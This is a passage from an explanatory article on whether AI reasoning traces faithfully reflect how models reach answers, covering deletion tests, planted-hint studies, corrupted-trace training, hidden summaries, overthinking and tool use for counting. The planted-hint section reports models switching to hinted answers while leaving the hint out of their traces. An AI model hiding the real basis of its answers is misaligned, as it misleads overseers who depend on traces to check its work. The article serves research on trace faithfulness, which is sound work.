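Deletion tests measure whether a step affects the model's answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes a 2025 study in which researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' traces had little effect on answers to mathematics questions.

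A model that recovers after a step in its trace is edited may still have used the original step the first time, then recalculated it from the question when the edited version looked wrong. An answer that changes to match the edit is stronger evidence because it shows that the model can use what is written there, but it doesn't show that the trace describes everything the model did.

### Planting a hint

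Another test gives the model a reason for its answer that the researcher knows about, then checks whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, asked 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the suggested option. The measure is then

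faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The rate was 69.7% across 10,276 influenced answers and ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. It was 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer, 53.9% for the professor and 79.4% for an answer key the hint described as stolen. Model size explained little of the difference.

Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models acknowledged hints much less often, 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's test, but that isn't clear evidence of improvement, because Young used more explicit hints and broader criteria for counting a hint as acknowledged, and the provider may have updated the model.

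The measured faithfulness rate also depends on the grading method. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), graded the same 10,276 answers three ways. Matching key phrases gave a rate of 74.4%, and adding a panel of language models to judge the unclear cases gave 82.6%. The 69.7% figure came from a single, stricter judge, which required the trace to rely on the hint and not just mention it.

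Readers who see only the final answer miss most of these acknowledgements. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 hint-influenced answers from 12 open-weight models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its trace in 55.4% of cases, and in neither the trace nor the answer text in 11.8%.

A trace that mentions using a hint may still misdescribe other parts of the computation, so 69.7% is not the share of traces that are faithful overall. Most miscounts also involve no hint. Traces for reversed comparisons have a similar omission even though no hint is involved, because they never mention the bias towards yes or no behind the incompatible answers.

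### Training on corrupted traces

If traces help because of what they mean, training a model on meaningless traces should remove the benefit. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on corrupted traces but kept the correct answers. In some training sets, they scrambled the opening sentences of each trace. In another, they paired each problem with the trace from a different problem.

| Training traces | Accuracy, 1–15 operations | Accuracy, 15 operations | Accuracy, 23 operations |
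|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid | 100% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

The model trained on other problems' traces answered 82% of problems correctly within the training range, although every trace it wrote was irrelevant. The model that wrote no trace did better, so the irrelevant traces did not help, and the first model was solving the short problems without using them. Its accuracy is therefore not strong evidence that the content of a trace doesn't matter.

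The scrambled traces are better evidence that a trace can help without being a valid argument. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy at 15 operations was 75%, compared with 25% without a trace. However, the later sentences were intact and may have contained the useful computation.

Training also affected whether the traces included unnecessary steps. On problems with 15 operations, the model left out unneeded quantities in 99.9% of its traces after training on traces with no unnecessary steps, but in only 40% after training on traces that calculated every quantity. A concise trace may therefore reflect the style of the training data instead of a plan for the problem.

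*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* also found a weak link between correct traces and correct answers, after training models on question answering with either correct or incorrect traces. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems. These experiments show what training can produce, but not how often the traces of commercial models are unrelated to their answers.

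Some models can even benefit from text unrelated to the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, inserted the same filler, such as a list of animals, before every answer. Accuracy rose in some of the 13 models they tested, by up to 13 percentage points. When Qwen3-235B had to count the variables in a piece of code, all 17 kinds of filler helped. The filler may give the network more room to compute, but it also changes token positions and how attention spreads over the tokens. In one multiplication test, the filler helped even when no information from the question could reach it.

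### Evidence of an error, or text that helps

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, summarised the evidence for Quanta Magazine as showing that written reasoning improves results, that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model, and that much of the text can be removed.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a co-author of the study with spoiled traces, compares traces to mumbling that jogs the memory, where the words may matter little as long as they bring up something useful. William Merrill, whose theorems show what written steps add to a transformer, told Quanta, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and says the company's model reasons as a human would. He attributes Apple's puzzle results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

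There is also evidence that traces show how the answer was reached on some problems but not on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx showing that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to solve the task. It also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. These findings are compatible, since a model may need its trace for a hard problem but not for an easy one.

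This position fits the results on counting. The models that Shan and colleagues examined relied on their written lists, but some models that Dai and Fan tested gave correct totals without a complete written count. Researchers therefore have to check whether a trace is usable evidence for each task and model.

### When only a summary is available

Quanta reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. Users may instead see a summary, which may be written by another model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that summaries are much shorter than the traces and can make a check of an answer look like an independent derivation.

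The reasoning summary is sometimes empty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on court cases with three prompt settings. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under the three settings, although the models used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning.

A summary can also make a guess look like a calculation, and the summariser may introduce errors that are not in the trace. So the first wrong step in a summary may not be the first wrong step in the trace.

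### Which diagnoses survive an unfaithful trace

Some diagnoses describe only the text of the trace, so they hold even if the model reached its answer another way. Others are claims about causes and need further evidence.

| Diagnosis | Survives an unfaithful trace? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The trace skips the eighth item | Yes | The input and the full trace |
| Two statements contradict each other | Yes | The statements and the assumptions behind them |
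| The answer does not follow from the trace | Yes | The full trace and the answer |
| The skipped item made the total wrong | No | A test that corrects the step |
| The model counted in blocks of ten | No | Edits to the block totals, or to the activity inside the network |
| Nothing outside the trace influenced the answer | No | Tests of each suspected influence, which cannot rule out all others |

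In the earlier example of 37 items, the model counted the last block of seven as six and answered 36. That error may not have caused the wrong total. To test whether it did, a researcher can change the six to a seven, delete everything after it and let the model continue several times. The researcher should also let the model continue from the unedited line, because some attempts might succeed without the correction. If the answer is usually 37 with the correction and 36 without it, the model was using the count written in the trace. If the answer stays at 36 in both cases, the total probably came from somewhere else.

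This test requires the full trace and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. With only a summary of the trace, a researcher can still change the input and see which changes bring the error back, but cannot identify the step where the error began.

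## What longer thinking and outside tools change

Editing one step of a trace tests whether that step affected the answer. Turning reasoning off tests what the whole trace contributes, which is typically nothing when the task is counting identical items.

### The same models with reasoning on and off

Many current models are hybrids, meaning users can turn written reasoning on or off without changing the model's weights. Dai and Fan measured the counting capacity (CC) of 90 hybrids in both modes. Some providers ignore a request to turn reasoning off, so Dai and Fan checked how many tokens each model used. Eight models reasoned in both modes and five in neither. Excluding these left 77 valid pairs.

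The median change in CC across these pairs was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. The middle half of the changes ranged from a loss of three items to a gain of seven. Two scans of a model that can count about 50 items can differ by more than that, even in the same mode.

Some models did change a lot. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. In separate tests of open-weight models, reasoning raised the CC of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models by 64% and 113%. In their traces, the two models listed the items again with regular subtotals. They had the least precise internal counts of the six models that Dai and Fan probed, so written counting may help most when a model's immediate count is poor.

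### A larger token allowance

A tight token limit could have hidden a benefit. In 16 of the 77 pairs, the reasoning model used up its 8,192 tokens before wrong answers determined its CC, so the measured CC was only a lower bound. Dai and Fan scanned these 16 pairs again with 32,768 tokens. The table shows six of them and marks each lower bound with a plus sign.

| Model | Reasoning off | On, 8,192 tokens | On, 32,768 tokens |
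|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 70+ | 80+ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (0813) | 36 | 96+ | 121 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46 | 45+ | 37 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76 | 56+ | 93 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | 41+ | 40+ |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 320 | 264+ | 331+ |

The larger allowance raised the measured capacities of the 16 models by a median of about a dozen items, but it raised the median change across all 77 pairs only from zero to one. Six of the models reached a limit set by wrong answers. The other ten still had no firm limit, so an even larger allowance might help some of them.

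Most of the extra tokens went into recounting. Listing the items once takes three or four tokens per item. In six models that Dai and Fan examined more closely, traces within the reliable range used 9 to 230 tokens per item, because the models listed the items several times and added subtotals and checks. Token use jumped just past the limit. One model's median rose from 1,400 tokens over the last ten lengths before its limit to 21,000 over the next ten. Eight of the rescanned models spent all 32,768 tokens on sequences of 40 to 100 items.

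### A larger gain on object tracking

Reasoning helped far more in Dai and Fan's object-tracking test. With it, 12 of 13 hybrids could follow more swaps, by a median factor of 4.6. The gain was uneven, as the results for four of the hybrids show.

| Model | CC, reasoning off → on | Swaps, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 113 → 152 | 4 → 700+ |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 → 622 | 97 → 300+ |
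| Claude Opus 4.5 | 580 → 620 | 131 → 328+ |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 364 → 364 | 46 → 46 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only hybrid model with a well-established limit in both modes, and it showed no gain. The 95% interval for the median factor runs from 2.5 to 59, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

Dai and Fan also asked control questions to find out why tracking fails. At and beyond their limits, the models could name the two locations in the last swap 89% of the time. When the prompt stated the final arrangement, they answered correctly 96% of the time. But beyond the limit they tracked the object correctly only 20% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four locations. They could read the list and answer the question, but they had lost track of the arrangement. A written trace can let them recover it, because the swaps serve as landmarks.

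### When more reasoning makes a count worse

Longer reasoning can make a model miscount even two objects. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that began with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ended by asking for the number of fruits, which was always two. In between, they placed one to five distractors, which were either irrelevant statements with numbers or snippets of Python code.

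The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They used the prompt or a setting to ask for more or less reasoning. They also let the model choose its own length, took five answers to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest.

With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning in both tests. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it did not show this drop when the researchers requested more reasoning. OpenAI's o3 was steadier. With Python distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% as the researchers requested more reasoning, while o3's improved.

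When asked to count two fruits, the models first focused on the irrelevant details, then considered the simple answer, and finally went back to the details. Two fruits are too few to lose count of, so the error is closer to misreading the question than to losing a running total. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less affected by such distractors.

### Correct answers that later steps overturn

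A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by cutting each trace at every line break and adding a phrase that forced the model to answer immediately. They call it harmful overthinking when at least one forced answer is right but the final answer is wrong. Most of their tests involved images, but they also tested two models on text questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

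| Model and test | Right at the end | Right earlier, wrong at the end | Right at some point |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3, AIME | 58.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, AIME | 38.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% |

The last column gives the accuracy a model would have if it always stopped at its first correct answer. No real system could do this, because it would need the correct answer in advance.

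The GPQA figures probably overstate how often the models solved a problem and then lost the solution. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen3's traces had about 126 steps on average, each another chance to guess. Five independent random guesses would include the right option 76% of the time. Lucky guesses are much less likely on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In the image tests, harmful overthinking was also more common on questions without options (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), the opposite of what lucky guesses would produce.

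In one image question, the model had to count bricks. It reached the correct answer of six, then wrote that two bricks were missing on the right side and changed its answer to five. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had misread the picture. A judge model attributed most of the overturned answers in the image tests to misread images or faulty logic, and relatively few to calculation errors.

Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping earlier, ending a trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for two steps. This shortened the average trace in the image tests from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. An answer can stay the same for two steps and still be wrong, and if the trace ends there, the model can't correct it.

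A different stopping rule, from *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), did save tokens. It uses a small classifier trained to label each step as the model writes it, and stops the model when its steps shift from restating the problem and recalling definitions to verifying and concluding. On standard tests this saved 20% to 50% of the tokens with about the same accuracy, but on harder problems accuracy fell more.

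Belkhiter and colleagues found that in traces that ended with the right answer, the models had first reached it within 33% of the steps on average. Much of the later checking was therefore unnecessary. The analysis does not measure how often checking does harm, because it left out failed traces.

### Why long traces fail more often

Failed traces tend to be longer than successful ones, but they also differ from successful traces of similar length. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 960 traces from a small Nvidia model, 32 for each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, and sorted them into five groups by length. In every group except the longest, failed traces recomputed known values 1.5 to 3 times as often as successful ones. In the shortest group, the rate was 14.6 per 100 words for failed traces and 4.9 for successful ones.

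A program found the recomputations by looking for numbers that appeared at least three times near arithmetic signs. It could not distinguish pointless repetitions from those the solution needed.

A hard problem can make a trace longer and the answer more likely to be wrong, so the length or repetition of failed traces doesn't show that extra reasoning caused the failure. Suppose longer reasoning would raise accuracy from 80% to 90% on easy problems and from 20% to 40% on hard ones. If a model reasons briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones, its short traces will be right 80% of the time and its long traces 40%. Longer reasoning then looks harmful, although it helps on both kinds of problem.

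Comparing several answers to the same question controls for problem difficulty, and DeepSeek R1's drop from 70% to 30% came from such a comparison. Comparing traces of equal length does not, because they can still come from problems of unequal difficulty. Even when the question is the same, mistakes could be causing the longer traces, since a model that has already gone wrong may write more because its results do not fit together.

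An experiment has to change the amount of reasoning and then measure accuracy. When Gema and colleagues did this, R1's drop in accuracy disappeared. They found a similar discrepancy on logic puzzles that require combining many clues. Longer answers were generally less accurate when the models chose their own length, but accuracy mostly rose or showed no clear trend when the researchers requested more reasoning.

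Claude Opus 4's drop on the fruit questions appeared in both tests, so it is better evidence that more reasoning can do harm. But the prompts' wording may have contributed to the drop, because they asked for more reasoning with phrases such as "think harder", which could have suggested that the simple answer was a trap.

Lee and colleagues' training experiments suggest that the content of the extra steps matters more than their number. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests barely changed when they added a reward for brevity to ordinary reinforcement learning (56.9%, compared with 57.0% without it). A second method rewarded the parts of a trace that led to a correct intermediate answer and penalised those that led away from one. Adding this method to a stronger form of reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 58.1% to 59.5%, with traces of about the same length. The gain is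 small, and accuracy on one of the four tests fell by 2.8 points.

### Letting a program hold the state

A model that runs code doesn't have to keep the state of a task in text. To count the e's in "seventeen", it can write `"seventeen".count("e")` and have a Python interpreter run it. The interpreter reads the word letter by letter, keeps the total in a variable and returns 4, so the model doesn't have to find its last written count or its place in the word. The model can still write the wrong program, supply the wrong input or misreport the result.

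Guo and colleagues measured the benefit on their swap puzzles, in which a model must rearrange a row of items by swapping adjacent ones. In one condition, the models could call a solver that finds the shortest sequence of swaps. The table shows accuracy on puzzles that need more than 20 swaps.

| Model | Written reasoning only | With the solver |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 85% |
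| GPT-4o | 28% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 93% |

Across all 12 models, accuracy was 17% to 42% with written reasoning alone and 76% to 94% with the solver. Asking for longer reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, and telling the model how many swaps the shortest solution needs raised it by 3.6 to 6.9 points.

The gap overstates what a model would gain from a tool that only tracked the row, because the solver also chooses the swaps. Guo and colleagues call the gap an upper bound because their solver never makes a mistake. But a model that can write code may not need a special solver. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target always brings the row one swap closer to it, so a short sorting program is enough.

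The remaining 6% to 24% of failures came from the exchange between model and tool, such as badly formatted requests and mistakes in copying out the solution. Smaller models made more of these errors. The solver improved accuracy at every depth, including depths where unaided accuracy was still above 50%.

A correct value from a tool does not always lead to a correct answer. Abdollahi and colleagues took 439 of the computation errors from their study of simulated programs, such as a trace in which Gemini worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 instead of 8. For each error, they wrote and ran a line of Python that did the calculation. They then gave the model the correct part of its trace and the right value, and asked it to finish. The models still got 181 wrong, a reduction in errors of just over 58%, and the results were similar for all four models.

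In the remaining cases, some models failed to use the value in their reasoning, and others made a new error afterwards. Some traces also contained mistakes in loops or branches that a correct number could not fix.

The experiment shows how well models can use a correction, but not whether they would call a tool at the right time, because the researchers found each error and wrote the code themselves. They also didn't test how often the models succeeded when they tried again from the same point without the correction, so some of the 58% may be due to the second attempt.

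A tool tracks only the state that the model passes to it. In Pai and Xian's test with the MD5 function, tools did all the arithmetic, but the model still had to keep track of the rounds and sometimes skipped eight of them. A program that ran the whole loop would have kept track of the rounds too.

### Copying data into a tool

A program can also return an exact result for the wrong data. In Dai and Fan's copying test, two models had to pass a run of identical items to a tool. The first copied the run exactly only up to 420 items, and the second only up to 448. Beyond those lengths, the first model's copies were 50 to 200 items short, and the second's were up to 475 items too long. The test covered only two models and identical items, so it doesn't show how far models can copy ordinary data, which has more distinctive items to mark position.

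Neither model's tool call failed when the model had miscopied the list. If a prompt contains 600 items and the model copies only 500 of them into a counting program, the program will correctly count the copy and report 500, which is the wrong total for the prompt. That result looks more reliable than a count in a trace because it came from code. Rerunning the program on the same copy would give the same wrong number.

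Dai and Fan point out that the model doesn't have to copy a long sequence if the tool accepts a reference to the data. The software around the model first saves the user's input under a name, such as `items.txt`. The model then writes `open("items.txt").read().count("a")`, and the program reads the original file. The model writes the same short line whether the file holds 40 items or 40,000.

The model can still name the wrong file or count the wrong symbol, but a reader can see either mistake in a single line of code. When one tool produces a long list for another, it should also save the list and pass on only its name, so that the model doesn't have to copy the list between them.
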